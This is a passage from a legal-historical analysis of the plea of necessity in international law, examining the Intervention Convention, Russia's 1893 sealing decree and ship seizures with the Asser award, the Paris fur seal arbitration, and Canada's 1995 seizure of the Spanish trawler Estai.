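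Britain would therefore have had a right to bomb the wreck on 28 March, but it would probably have breached its duty to consult Liberia. It would have owed nothing for the ship unless the bombing went beyond what was reasonably necessary. To contest this in arbitration, Barracuda would have needed a State to act for it. Bermuda was a British territory, so Liberia was the most likely candidate, but it had shown little interest in the ship.

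### More substances and a lower threshold of harm

The 1969 treaty applied only to crude oil, fuel oil, diesel oil and lubricating oil. Delegates at Brussels already saw that this was too narrow, and IMCO's *Final Act of the International Legal Conference on Marine Pollution Damage* (1970) includes a resolution on other pollutants. A conference in London adopted a Protocol in 1973, and it came into force ten years later. IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* explains that the Protocol extends the 1969 treaty's system to a list of other substances, mainly with chemical cargoes in mind, and to unlisted substances with substantially similar characteristics. States updated the list in 1996 and 2002, according to Compendium Coast and Sea (2018).

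Article 221 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea changed the threshold of harm by omitting the 1969 convention's words "grave and imminent danger". The article's wording dates from 1978, when governments were still negotiating the UN convention and the tanker Amoco Cadiz had just run aground off Brittany. The United Nations' *38th meeting of the Third Committee* (1978) records a draft of the article, then numbered 222, which the final convention kept almost word for word. The draft preserves the right of States to take measures beyond their territorial sea that are "proportionate to the actual or threatened damage". As in 1969, the pollution must follow a casualty and be reasonably likely to have major harmful consequences.

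This could affect how early a coastal State may act. If a crippled tanker were 100 miles offshore in calm weather, with a storm forecast for the following week, the flag State could object under the 1969 treaty that the danger was not yet imminent. Under Article 221, the coastal State would only have to show that it could reasonably expect major harm and that its response was proportionate. The article also applies everywhere beyond the territorial sea, which avoids an argument over whether a right "on the high seas" still covers the 200-mile zones that the 1982 convention gave to coastal States.

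Governments disagreed about how much the new draft changed. Turkey said the Amoco Cadiz had shown why coastal States needed to be able to act beyond their territorial sea, and Tunisia thought it illogical to deny them effective powers there. The Soviet Union accepted the draft because of special problems, particularly those of France, but insisted it gave coastal States no wider rights than the 1969 treaty. In the Soviet view, a State still could not act before a casualty or against an undamaged ship. Greece, which had a long coastline and a large shipping industry, said the draft created no new rights and left existing ones unchanged.

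Greece was correct about the form of the article, which provides that nothing in that part of the convention shall "prejudice" the right of States to act. A State that relies on the article must therefore find the right itself in another treaty or in custom. The missing words make it easier to argue that custom now has a lower threshold than the 1969 treaty, but they do not prove it.

### Two readings of the treaty

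Lawyers have drawn different conclusions from the decision to write the Intervention Convention. In 1980 the International Law Commission held that a State can still plead necessity wherever no treaty applies. On this reading, the Convention regulates one kind of emergency and leaves the plea available for others, which might include a dangerous foreign server. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, infers instead that States preferred agreed rules to letting any State that felt threatened judge for itself.

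Sloane has doubts about a general defence of necessity that a State can raise against almost any obligation, but he thinks necessity rules can be valuable in a particular field if they have a clear purpose and effective institutions control their use. The Intervention Convention is a good example of the kind of rule he accepts.

| | Plea of necessity under Article 25 | Intervention Convention |
|---|---|---|
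| Status of the act | A breach that the plea excuses | The exercise of a right |
| Interest at risk | An essential interest | A coastline or related interests, including tourism |
| Choice of measure | The only way to avert the peril | Reasonably necessary and proportionate |
| The State's own part in the emergency | Defeats the plea if substantial | No express condition |
| Consultation | No separate duty | Required, except in extreme urgency |
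| Compensation | Left open | Due for damage from excessive measures |
| Disputes | Peaceful settlement, with no set procedure | Conciliation, then arbitration if a State requests it |

The treaty has stricter procedures than the plea, which supports Sloane. Britain also complained about the existing law in its note to IMCO, which supports him too. But the treaty's substantive conditions are easier to meet. A State does not have to prove that it had no other option, and damage to tourism can be enough. Even a government that firmly believed in the plea of necessity would have had good reasons to want this treaty, so the treaty's existence does not show that States thought the plea was missing from the law or wanted to abolish it. States also kept some unilateral judgement, since the coastal State still decides whether to act.

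The ILC can point to Article VII, under which the treaty does not prejudice any "otherwise applicable right", except as it specifically provides. If a plea of necessity existed before 1969, this clause makes it hard to argue that the treaty ended it. But the clause doesn't name the rights it preserves, so it cannot prove that the plea was one of them.

The two readings give different results for a warship leaking oil near a foreign coast. The treaty forbids measures against warships "under the present Convention". The ILC's reading suggests that the coastal State may still plead necessity, because the treaty does not cover the ship. A lawyer who follows Sloane could reply that States left warships out on purpose and that the plea would undo their bargain. Sloane similarly warns that a general defence could give a State "two bites at the apple", because a State that fails the specific test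 for its field could then try the general one. Article 25 partly deals with this by barring the plea where the obligation itself excludes necessity. But the words "under the present Convention" seem to leave open whether the treaty excludes the plea, so the text slightly favours the ILC's reading.

The 1978 debate complicates both readings. The draft of Article 221 referred to rights under international law, "both customary and conventional". Australia welcomed this wording, while the United States wanted to examine it closely. Even the Soviet Union, which read the article narrowly, accepted that States outside the 1969 treaty could intervene within that treaty's limits. Several governments were thus willing to recognise a right to intervene that did not depend on joining the treaty.

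However, they were discussing a specific right to act after accidents at sea. If custom contains such a right, a State that uses it properly does not break an obligation and does not need to plead necessity. The debate took place eleven years after the bombing, so it is poor evidence that the right existed in 1967. The treaty and the debate therefore support a rule about ships in distress much more directly than they support a general plea of necessity.

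## Russia's seizure of sealing ships and its decree of 1893

The Intervention Convention covers ships that have had an accident. In the 1890s Russia wanted to stop foreign ships that were in good order and were hunting seals outside territorial waters, which the law generally allowed. This is harder to justify than bombing a wreck, because the ships had crews and owners who were still using them. But it is a more useful precedent in one respect, because Russia wrote to the British Government to explain why it thought it could act, whereas Britain gave no legal defence of bombing the Torrey Canyon in 1967.

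### Two disputes over fur seals

Fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and feed in the open sea. The State that owns the islands can limit killing on land, but in the 1890s anyone could hunt seals from ships more than three nautical miles from shore, a practice known as pelagic sealing. Hunters at sea could not easily tell females from males, and when they killed a nursing mother, her pup starved on shore. Heavy pelagic sealing could therefore empty a breeding ground even if the State managed it carefully.

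The United States and Russia both sent cruisers against foreign sealers. The United States owned the Pribilof Islands in the eastern Bering Sea, and between 1886 and 1890 it seized British ships there, many of them Canadian. Court papers in Gresham's *Mr. Gresham to Mr. Bayard* (1893) show that American prosecutors charged one ship, the Thornton, under American domestic law with killing seals "within the limits of Alaska Territory". Britain objected, and the two governments took the dispute to an arbitral tribunal in Paris, which ruled in August 1893.

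Russia owned the Commander Islands, on the western side of the Bering Sea. Its cruisers captured American and British sealing ships in 1891 and 1892, and in early 1893 it banned sealing in part of the high seas. The ILC cites this ban as a precedent for necessity. The dispute is easy to confuse with the Paris case because both concerned the same kind of seal in the same sea, and Britain objected in both.

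The disputes were also connected. While they waited for the arbitration, Britain and the United States agreed on temporary limits to sealing on the American side. According to Hansard, Sir Edward Grey, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons in March 1893 that Russia blamed this agreement for the "special circumstances" on its own side. Presumably sealers who could no longer hunt near the Pribilofs had moved west. If so, Britain had unintentionally helped create the danger Russia complained of.

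### The British ships captured in 1892

In the summer of 1892, Russian cruisers seized several British sealing schooners, including the Rosie Olsen, the Marie, the Carmolite and the Vancouver Belle. The Law Officers, the British Government's senior legal advisers, considered the captures that November in an opinion from the files of the Public Record Office. Both the Russians and the ships' masters said the captures took place more than three miles from land. Russia could not easily claim that its waters extended further, because its foreign minister had told the United States in 1882 that Russia's ban on hunting applied "strictly to the territorial waters of Russia only".

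Russia's defence was therefore about poaching. Its officials asked whether a cruiser that had seen a ship hunting seals inside territorial waters could chase it into the open sea and capture it. The British Foreign Secretary, Lord Rosebery, thought it would be hard to object to an unbroken chase that had begun inside the three-mile limit, and the Law Officers agreed. In 1890 they had accepted that Russia could seize a ship outside the limit if the ship's boats were hunting inside it. But the evidence suggested that the cruisers had not followed the schooners out of Russian waters.

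The Law Officers also noticed that in its draft protest Britain argued that there had been no proper pursuit, but did not deny that the ships had been poaching. They advised that Britain's position would be much stronger, morally as well as legally, if it could deny the poaching.

A Russian commission later found that four of the seizures were legal. In November 1893 the Law Officers replied to its reasoning in another opinion in the Public Record Office files:

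- Russia could capture a poacher on the high seas only after a "hot and continuous" pursuit that left no reasonable doubt that it had caught the right ship.
- A ship was answerable for its boats if they were acting with the master's consent, but the rule on pursuit still applied.
- A cruiser could not search a ship on mere suspicion and then justify the seizure by what it found on board, unless a treaty allowed this.

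They advised the Government not to abandon any of the claims yet. They added that if the Government became satisfied that a ship had been poaching, how far to protect the offenders would be a matter of policy.

Both sides were arguing about the limits of a right, and a State acting within its rights does not need to plead necessity. Even if the pursuit was unlawful, Russia had not said that it captured these particular ships because that was the only way to save the seals.

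### What Russia said about the decree

The ban of 1893 covered waters within 10 nautical miles of the Russian coast and 30 miles of the Commander Islands. Russia explained it to the British ambassador, Sir Robert Morier, in a note dated 24 February (12 February in the calendar Russia then used). The ILC quoted this note in its 2001 commentary. Russia described the ban's purpose again in a second note, the *Note of the Russian Minister of Foreign Affairs to Sir Robert Morier*, dated 6 April 1893.

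In the February note, Russia spoke of the "absolute necessity of immediate provisional measures". "Absolute necessity" comes close to the later requirement that an act be the only way to avert the peril. The measures had to be immediate because the hunting season was about to start. In April the ministry explained that there had been no time to negotiate a full agreement first, because the talks would have raised questions of principle as well as interest. The measures were "provisional", so Russia was not announcing a permanent extension of its waters.

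Russia also stressed that the measures were "essentially precautionary" and taken "under the pressure of exceptional circumstances". The word "precautionary" fits poorly with a plea of necessity, which requires more than the fear of a possible danger. But the April note described a more definite peril. The ministry wrote that it wanted only the minimum protection needed to prevent "the extinction of the object of the discussion" before negotiations began.

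In the February note, Russia also compared its position to force majeure and self-defence. Neither comparison works in modern terms, because Russia had chosen its measures deliberately and the sealers were private hunters, not an attacking State. The ministry repeated the comparison to self-defence in April, when it called the ban "measures of legitimate defense". The ILC instead classed the case as necessity. That is reasonable, because the facts fit necessity better than either defence Russia mentioned, but the ILC had to supply part of the legal theory itself.

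The best evidence for the ILC's reading is that Russia apparently accepted the ordinary rule, as a state pleading necessity does. According to Grey, Russia had told Britain that it did not wish to dispute the generally recognised rules on territorial waters, but that special circumstances required special measures for a time.

The April note qualifies this admission. The ministry said that in a full negotiation it would have reserved its freedom to decide what measures the seals needed, including "special rights of protection" beyond territorial waters. Russia was therefore keeping open the possibility of claiming a permanent right, as the United States was then doing in Paris.

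### Why the defence of the decree does not cover the seizures

In the Russian correspondence, the phrases about necessity, exceptional circumstances and legitimate defence all describe the new measures of 1893. The ministry said that a special commission had already examined the British ships captured in 1892 "on the basis of the general principles of international law". Later writers often confuse the seizures with the decree and write as if Russia had pleaded necessity for capturing the ships, which the correspondence does not support.

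The dates also count against the usual version. Russia captured the ships in 1892 and announced the ban in February 1893, so the ban cannot have been the legal basis for the captures. If Russia had thought that the danger to the seals also excused the captures, it would have had an obvious reason to say so in April, because Britain had just insisted on preserving its claims.

The British Government also handled the ban and the captured ships separately. On 1 June 1893 it gave the Commons its correspondence about the ban and the resulting agreement (Hansard). Russia's reply about the ships followed in a different paper on 19 June (Hansard).

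This limits the incident's value as a precedent on foreign property. Russia meant to enforce the ban by capturing ships, so its plea of necessity would eventually have had to cover seizure. But the two governments were disputing the details of earlier captures, which Russia defended as law enforcement.

### Britain's answer

Rosebery answered the February note on 17 March by offering terms. The Russian ministry summarised them in its April note:

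- Britain would forbid its subjects to hunt seals within the 10-mile and 30-mile zones, and British cruisers would help to enforce this. Russia would hand over any British ship it captured there to a British cruiser or to the nearest British authority.
- Russia would limit the number of seals it killed on the islands.
- A British agent could visit the islands to see how the arrangement was working.
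- British ships could still use Russian ports for shelter, repairs and supplies.
- The arrangement would not apply to past events, particularly the captures of 1892.

The two governments disagreed about whether Russia had proposed measures or given notice of them. Grey told the Commons that Russia had "proposed" measures that were now under discussion. The Russian ministry replied to Rosebery that it had written in February to notify Britain of measures, not to propose an agreement. The difference matters for the plea because a State that invokes necessity acts without permission rather than seeking it through a proposal.

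Russia nevertheless accepted most of the terms. It agreed to kill no more than 30,000 seals on the islands that year, instead of the average of 50,000 provided for in its contract with a sealing company. But it refused to hand over captured ships. A Russian captain would have had to search a long coast for a British cruiser or sail 3,000 miles to Victoria in British Columbia, and the ministry said this would have left its cruisers no time to guard the seals. It also complained that the offer of reciprocity was worthless, because no Russian ships hunted seals at sea. It wanted to take offenders to its own port of Petropavlovsk.

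Britain seems to have won this point within a few weeks. The agreement rested on a Russian letter of 10 May, and in an opinion of June 1894 the Law Officers, Rigby and Reid, questioned whether a British consul in Japan had complied with its third clause when he failed to bring a ship to trial, so Britain had evidently undertaken to try at least some of the offenders itself. Parliament passed an Act to enforce the arrangement. A Canadian official, Robert Venning, served as the British agent, according to the title of his *Report of the British agent to the Russian seal islands* (1894).

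Thomas Gibson Bowles, an MP, was unhappy that Russian cruisers might capture British ships on the high seas. Grey told him on 6 June that Britain would "waive the right which they have outside territorial waters to object" to a ban on British sealing, but only inside the agreed zones (Hansard). When Bowles pressed him, Grey added that the Government was entitled to decide whether to exercise its right to object to a seizure.

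This is poor evidence that Britain accepted Russia's plea of necessity. A government can waive a right to object only if it believes it has one, and Britain would have had none if the plea had succeeded, because Russia would have been committing no wrong. After the agreement, a Russian cruiser that stopped a British sealer inside the zones had Britain's consent, whether or not there was an emergency.

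In return, Britain also obtained a reduction in the number of seals killed on the islands, inspection by its own agent and continued access to Russian ports, and it kept its claims for the captured ships. The zones were fairly small, so Canadian sealers could still hunt in most of the open sea. Rosebery probably thought this was better than another season of captures and protests.

The British Government had another reason not to accept Russia's argument. In April 1893 its lawyers were in Paris arguing that the United States had no right to protect seals beyond the three-mile limit. One of them, according to the proceedings reproduced by the Canadian Institute for Historical Microreproductions, was Sir Charles Russell, who had signed the Law Officers' opinion on the Russian captures. If Britain had conceded that the danger to the seals justified Russia's ban, American counsel could have used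 the concession against it.

On the other hand, Britain does not appear to have told Russia that international law contained no such plea. Rosebery accepted zones of the same width as those in the decree, which suggests he took the danger seriously. The incident therefore meets the ILC's weaker test, that a plea was "at least not rejected". But Britain avoided the question by agreeing to the ban, so its failure to reject the plea is weak evidence of its view of the law.

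### Whether the decree met the conditions for necessity

Even if Britain had answered the plea on its merits, Russia would have had trouble meeting some of the conditions in what is now Article 25. The ILC's 2001 commentary treats the natural environment as the essential interest, but the governments wrote more about the sealing industry. Grey spoke of "Russian sealing interests", and Russia wanted to preserve the seals partly so that it could keep killing tens of thousands of them each year. An important industry may still be an essential interest, but the case is less purely about conservation than the ILC's account suggests.

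The killing on land also casts some doubt on Russia's claim of peril. A government that expected the seals to die out within a season or two is unlikely to have let a company take 30,000 of them. Russia could reply that hunters on land could select young males and spare the breeding females, while hunters at sea could not. If the islands were well managed, this is a fair reply, and cutting the kill on land would not have been enough to save the herd.

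Russia's claim that the ban was the only way is harder to defend. Britain offered terms within a month of the February note and the two governments had an agreement by May, so cooperation was possible. However, Russia may have got a quick answer only because it had already announced the ban. The hunting season had also opened by the time of the April note, and hunters might have killed many seals each week without protection.

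Russia's strongest point was that its measures were modest. The zones left most of the high seas open, applied for a limited time and threatened no essential British interest. A State that protects animals or fish that cross its maritime limits will usually face similar questions about whether it had alternatives and whether its measures were proportionate, as Canada did when it seized the Spanish trawler Estai in 1995.

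### The claims and the award of 1902

The British claims moved slowly. Canada's fisheries minister, Charles Hibbert Tupper, suggested that a joint commission take evidence in both countries, with arbitration if the governments still disagreed. In 1895 officials were still discussing how to calculate the sums. A letter by Bertie, a Foreign Office official, mentions figures for two other ships, the Ariel and the Willie McGowan, as a guide for the remaining claims.

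The American claims led to a ruling. In 1900 Russia and the United States agreed to submit four cases to the Dutch jurist T. M. C. Asser, who was to apply the law in force when Russia took the ships. He decided all four against Russia on 29 November 1902. The sums come from Asser (1902), in *Award, United States of America v. Russia*:

| Ship | What Russia did | American claim | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
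| Cape Horn Pigeon | Detained a whaler for about three weeks in 1892 | $80,700 | $38,750 |
| James Hamilton Lewis | Confiscated a sealer and imprisoned its crew in 1891 | $101,336 | $28,588 |
| C. H. White | Confiscated a sealer and imprisoned its crew in 1892 | $150,720 | $32,444 |
| Kate and Anna | Took 124 sealskins in 1892 but released the ship | $14 a skin, plus the loss of 625 further seals | $1,488 |

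The total was $101,270, with interest at 6 per cent a year. Russia had already admitted owing compensation in two of the cases. It said a naval officer had mistaken the Cape Horn Pigeon for an illegal hunter, and it offered $2,500. Asser awarded far more, mainly because he held that compensation should include lost profit. He estimated that the ship would have caught another five whales that season. Russia also agreed to pay for the skins from the Kate and Anna, but Asser refused to compensate the captain for giving up the hunt, since nothing had prevented him from continuing outside Russian waters.

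Russia contested the other two cases. It said that the James Hamilton Lewis and the C. H. White had probably been sealing in its territorial waters, and that its cruisers could therefore pursue them beyond those waters. The Americans said the James Hamilton Lewis was about 20 miles from land when the cruiser seized it, and the Russians said 11 or 12. Asser did not need to settle the distance, because the ship was on the high seas either way. Nor did he decide whether the crews had been poaching, because in his view a State's jurisdiction ended at the edge of its territorial sea unless a treaty extended it, so even a poacher could not lawfully be pursued beyond that line.

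This was stricter than the British Law Officers' view, which is consistent with later law. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a State to continue an uninterrupted pursuit onto the high seas. Asser's reasoning on pursuit is therefore out of date, but his finding that Russia had no general authority over foreign sealers still holds.

Russia came closest to a conservation argument when it pointed out that the United States had itself claimed wide powers in the Bering Sea to preserve the seals. Asser replied that such a policy might be a desirable basis for an agreement, but could not bind a State that had not agreed to it, even one that had once argued for it.

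Asser recorded no plea of necessity, although he had the phrase about "legitimate defense" in front of him. Russia had attached its note of April 1893, which contained the phrase, to its last written pleading, as the contents list in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Whaling and Sealing Claims Against Russia* (1903) indicates. Russia still defended the captures as the pursuit of poachers, which is further evidence that it saw the decree and the seizures as separate matters.

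The award thus neither rejects necessity nor provides an example of it. It also does not help determine whether a State must pay for damage that necessity excuses, since Asser ordered Russia to pay for acts he had found illegal.

### Necessity before the Paris tribunal

In the Paris arbitration, American counsel argued that necessity allowed the United States to act beyond its own waters to protect the seals. Among their precedents, they cited Britain's destruction of the Caroline in American territory in 1837. This was a clever choice because Britain was now objecting to such reasoning.

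The two governments had asked the tribunal whether the United States had "any right" to protect or own the seals of its islands outside the ordinary three-mile limit. Five of the seven arbitrators, all but the two Americans, answered that it had none, according to the United Nations' *Award between the United States and the United Kingdom*, which reprints the decision of 15 August 1893.

The tribunal's answer counts against the plea of necessity, since the question was broad and the tribunal made no exception for emergencies. But the arbitrators gave no reasons and did not mention the plea. They may have thought that international law contained no such plea, that the danger was not grave enough, or that the question concerned only standing rights over the seals. Necessity would also excuse only a single breach of the law, which is different from a right to protect seals every year. The American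 seizures went on over several seasons, so they look more like enforcement of a permanent claim than a response to an emergency.

The tribunal accepted that the seals needed protection. The treaty between Britain and the United States allowed the tribunal to draw up joint rules if the United States had no right to act alone. It therefore told both States to forbid their citizens to hunt seals within 60 miles of the Pribilof Islands, twice the distance that Russia had chosen for the Commander Islands. It also closed a large part of the North Pacific to sealing from May to July and banned firearms for seal hunting in the Bering Sea. Because these rules rested on the consent of Britain and the United States, they could bind other countries only if those countries joined.

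A wider agreement took longer. The United States, Japan and Russia signed a treaty in 1897, but it could not take effect without Britain, which disapproved of it, according to a note on the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*. In the 1911 *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, all four States banned pelagic sealing across most of the North Pacific, and the owners of the breeding islands agreed to share their sealskins with the other parties.

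## Canada's seizure of the Spanish trawler Estai in 1995

On 9 March 1995 Canadian officials chased and seized the Spanish trawler Estai on the high seas off Newfoundland. As in the Russian dispute of 1893, a coastal State feared for animals that foreigners were catching just outside its maritime limit when the animals crossed it. Russia defended its captures as the pursuit of poachers from its own waters, but Canada openly seized a ship beyond its waters to protect the fish. The Estai case is therefore a more direct test of whether necessity can excuse seizing a working ship.

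### A fish stock on both sides of the limit

The dispute was over Greenland halibut, which Canadians call turbot. It lives in deep water along the edge of the continental shelf, both inside and outside the 200-mile zone where Canada controls fishing, so lawyers call it a straddling stock. Heavy fishing outside the zone also depletes the fish inside it, so Canada could not protect the stock by regulating only its own waters.

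Outside Canada's fishing zone, the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) regulated fishing. Its members, including Canada and the European Union (EU), set a total catch for each stock and divided it into quotas. The EU represented Spain and Portugal, whose ships made up most of its fleet there. A member that objected to a quota was not bound by it.

The EU often used this right to object. In its counter-memorial, a written pleading in the court case that followed the seizure, Canada (1996) counted 48 EU objections between 1985 and 1991. In 1986, for example, EU members had a joint quota of 12,345 tonnes for one cod stock but reported catching 30,285 tonnes. The EU accepted NAFO's cuts from 1992, but by then many stocks were collapsing and Canada was closing one fishery after another in its own waters. The Spanish fleet had meanwhile turned to Greenland halibut. By Canada's figures,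 the fleet's halibut catch rose from 13 tonnes in 1989 to about 35,000 tonnes in 1992.

### The statute and the reservation of 1994

On 10 May 1994 the Canadian Government introduced a bill to amend the Coastal Fisheries Protection Act, and it became law two days later. The amended Act let the Government list classes of foreign ships that had to follow Canadian conservation measures in NAFO's area of the high seas. Canadian officers could board and seize ships that did not comply, and could use force under certain conditions.

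The first regulations covered only stateless ships and ships under flags of convenience, which were ignoring NAFO's limits altogether. But the fisheries minister, Brian Tobin, told a parliamentary committee that the Government could apply the Act to any fishing vessel. At NAFO's meeting that September, the EU's representative complained that Canada could extend the regulations to a NAFO member's ships overnight (Keiver 1996, *The Turbot War*).

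On the day it introduced the bill, Canada also changed the terms on which it accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction. A State may agree in advance that other States can sue it there, but it may exclude some subjects through a reservation. Canada excluded disputes over its conservation measures for ships fishing in NAFO's area and the enforcement of those measures. The foreign minister, André Ouellet, said the Government had done this to protect the integrity of the new law.

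The reservation suggests that the Canadian government doubted it would win in court. Spain's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1995) quotes an acknowledgement in a 1990 official Canadian publication that international law did not yet permit a coastal State to manage fishing unilaterally beyond 200 miles. But a government confident of its case might still have wanted to avoid years of litigation while the fish disappeared.

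Canada had used this method before, in 1970, when it passed a law against pollution in Arctic waters up to 100 miles from its coast and made a similar reservation to keep disputes over it out of the ICJ. Other States largely came to accept the idea, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea includes an article on ice-covered waters. Pierre Trudeau, then prime minister, later wrote with his adviser Ivan Head that Canada had not breached international law but had acted where no law applied. Their argument was therefore not a plea of necessity. In 1994 Canada may have hoped to repeat its success by legislating first and waiting for international law to change.

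### The quota dispute

In September 1994, at Canada's request, NAFO agreed to manage Greenland halibut for the first time. Canada wanted a total catch of 15,000 tonnes for 1995 and the EU wanted 40,000. The members adopted a Norwegian compromise of 27,000 tonnes, with the EU abstaining. At a special meeting in Brussels on 1 February 1995, they voted six to five, with two abstentions, to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the EU 3,400, which Keiver puts at only 12 per cent of the EU's catch the year before.

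On 3 March the EU formally objected to its share of the total, though not to the total itself, and claimed 69 per cent, or 18,630 tonnes. If its ships had caught that much and the other members had caught their full quotas, the combined catch would have been about 42,000 tonnes, more than 50 per cent over the limit.

Canada added Spanish and Portuguese ships to its list on the same day. It also proposed that both sides stop fishing for Greenland halibut for 60 days while they negotiated, but EU ministers rejected this on 6 March. The Spanish ships had stopped fishing when Canada warned them about the new regulations. On 7 March Spain's fisheries secretary told their owners they could fish up to the EU's own quota, and the ships resumed fishing the next day.

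### The chase and the arrest

On 9 March a Canadian official told the Spanish embassy in Ottawa that Canada was ready to take any measures to stop overfishing, including "disabling force on vessels". He asked the embassy to tell the fleet not to resist and said Spain would be responsible for any damage if the fleet did. The embassy asked for written confirmation, and Spain later attached that request to its application to the ICJ.

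Three Canadian government vessels, the Cape Roger, the Leonard J. Cowley and the Sir Wilfred Grenfell, pursued the Estai that day. Canada told Spain in a note on 10 March that the Estai's crew had thrown the inspectors' boarding ladders into the sea, cut away their own trawl net and fled. It said that other Spanish ships had surrounded the Canadian vessels and tried to obstruct them, and that the Estai's captain had stopped after a Canadian patrol boat obtained authorisation and fired four warning shots across the trawler's bows.

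Spain's account differs from Canada's mainly in emphasis. Spain described repeated boarding attempts by men with automatic weapons and said that Canada had seriously endangered the crew. Canada insisted that its officers boarded "without the use of force" once the ship had stopped. Both governments agreed that warning shots were fired and put the arrest at about 4:50 p.m. Ottawa time. Spain gave the position as some 245 miles from the coast, about 45 miles beyond Canada's zone.

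The Canadians took the ship to St. John's, Newfoundland, arriving on 12 March. Prosecutors charged the captain and the ship with offences under the Coastal Fisheries Protection Act, including fishing for Greenland halibut. The captain was released that day on bail of C$8,000. The crew were also free to go, and Canada offered to fly them home, but they preferred to stay with their ship. The owners recovered the ship on 15 March by posting a bond of C$500,000, but stated that they did not recognise Canada's jurisdiction.

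Canadian officials said that the ship had been catching undersized fish and that the mesh of its net was too fine. Keiver gives the mesh as 120 millimetres, and later that year NAFO set a minimum of 130. Ritimo, a French information network, claimed in a note that the search had proved "beyond doubt" that the Spanish fleet was ignoring NAFO's rules.

Evidence from the Estai would have supported a report to Spain, the ship's flag State, but it did not give Canada the power to arrest the ship. Members of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) had already given one another's inspectors the right to board fishing ships and report offences, so an inspection of the Estai could have been lawful. But the inspectors had to pass their evidence to the flag State, which decided whether to prosecute. Canada had reason to be frustrated with this scheme, because it had issued 49 such reports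 against EU ships in 1994 and saw little response from Spain or Portugal.

### Whether Canada pleaded necessity

Sloane writes that Canada never invoked necessity for the Estai, and Canada's formal exchanges with Spain support him. In its note of 10 March, Canada called the arrest "necessary in order to put a stop to the overfishing", but this was not a plea of necessity, because Canada admitted no breach. It said that the officers had reason to suspect offences under Canadian law. This cannot be a defence in international law, because a State cannot use its own statute to excuse breaching an obligation to another State.

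Some of Canada's other statements come closer to a plea of necessity. In the 1994 Act, Parliament declared that the stocks were threatened with extinction, that Canada needed to take urgent measures and that it would keep looking for an international solution. Tobin described the new powers as temporary. In its counter-memorial, Canada argued that the crisis had required urgent action and that it had repeatedly tried to negotiate before the seizure. These points correspond to several conditions of Article 25, but Canada presented them as background to an argument about jurisdiction and deferred the question of whether the seizure was lawful.

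The best evidence of a plea of necessity is a memorandum of 19 April 1994 by the Legal Bureau of Canada's foreign ministry, quoted in part by Keiver. It names the doctrine and distinguishes it from self-defence and countermeasures. It describes a grave and imminent peril to the livelihoods of "scores of thousands of Canadians" and to the economy of the Atlantic provinces. It calls enforcement on the high seas "the only way to stop the fishing and save the stocks".

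However, the Legal Bureau wrote this almost a year before Canada seized the Estai, and was referring to ships under flags of convenience. Canada had arrested one of these, the Panamanian-flagged trawler Kristina Logos, earlier in the same month as the Bureau's comments. Keiver treats the argument as if Canada had also used it for the Estai, but the cases differ. Panama did not belong to NAFO and had done little to control its ships. Spain took part in NAFO through the EU, which had objected to its quota, as NAFO's treaty expressly allowed.

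Canada's lawyers knew about the plea of necessity, since Philippe Kirsch, who published the memorandum in a Canadian yearbook, later represented Canada at the ICJ. They probably chose not to use it for the Estai because it would have meant conceding that the seizure infringed Spain's rights. Canada also had arguments that did not require this concession. Some writers held that the law of the sea gave coastal States superior rights over straddling stocks, in which case Canada might not have broken any obligation. But even William Burke, an American scholar who supported such rights, saw no legal basis for enforcing them unilaterally beyond 200 miles.

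Malcolm Rowe, who advised Tobin during the dispute, and J. Alan Beesley, a former Canadian ambassador, wrote articles in 1995 defending the seizure on grounds of necessity. They also called it retorsion, which means an unfriendly but lawful response, such as closing ports to another State's ships. It is hard to rely on both defences, because a lawful act does not need necessity to excuse it. The articles show arguments Canada could have made, but they are not evidence of what it told Spain.

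### How the plea would have fared under Article 25

If Canada had pleaded necessity, it could have made a serious case. Fishing supported many towns in Newfoundland, and a government may reasonably regard the survival of a region's main industry as an essential interest. Cod had already collapsed quickly, with the spawning population of one stock falling by about 90 per cent in two years, according to Keiver. Greenland halibut was the last large groundfish stock in the area still worth fishing, and NAFO's scientists had warned in June 1994 that such a slow-growing fish probably could not sustain heavy catches. Canada had cut the catch in its own waters, tried to negotiate and offered to stop fishing for 60 days. It seized one ship, hurt nobody and released the ship within days of its arrival in port.

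Whether the peril was imminent is less certain. NAFO had allowed a catch of 27,000 tonnes for 1995, and Canada had accepted the largest share. As with Russia's seals, the size of the permitted catch casts doubt on how close the danger was. Canada could answer that 27,000 tonnes was safe but 42,000 would be too much. But the scientists' warning was about whether the stock could survive years of heavy fishing, and a single season above the limit would not necessarily have destroyed it. To meet the ICJ's test for a distant peril, Canada would have had to show that the collapse was already certain.

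Canada would have had more trouble showing that the seizure was the only way to protect the fish, because it had several alternatives:

- It could have given up part of its own quota. The two sides accepted the total and disagreed about how to divide it, so Canada could have brought the combined catch closer to the limit by fishing less. This would have been expensive and, in Canada's view, unfair, but even a costly alternative counts against the plea.
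- It could have continued to negotiate. Only six days passed between the EU's objection and the arrest. Keiver doubts that Canada had exhausted negotiation, and notes that it had offered the EU "transitional measures" in February but would not change the term, which the EU feared would imply acceptance of its small quota.
- It could have imposed trade sanctions, or used the refusal of port access more widely.
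- It could have gone to court. The ICJ can order temporary measures while a case is pending, but Canada had excluded such disputes by its own reservation, so it could hardly complain that no court was available.

None of these would have been certain to stop the Spanish ships in March. Negotiations might have continued for a long time while they fished, and the EU had exceeded its quotas for years. Canada's best reply is that it had only weeks to prevent heavy overfishing. But the ships had stopped fishing on 3 March without a seizure, and they resumed only because the Spanish Government encouraged them. This suggests pressure on Madrid and Brussels could still have stopped the fishing.

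The details of the operation also count against the plea. According to Canada's own account, the crew had cut away the trawl net before the warning shots, so the Estai was fleeing rather than fishing when the patrol boat fired. Canada could reply that the ship would have come back with a new net. But the regulations allowed officers to remove nets, which would have interrupted the fishing without the captain being arrested. The prosecution is even harder to defend as necessary, because punishing someone for past fishing saves fish only by deterring others.

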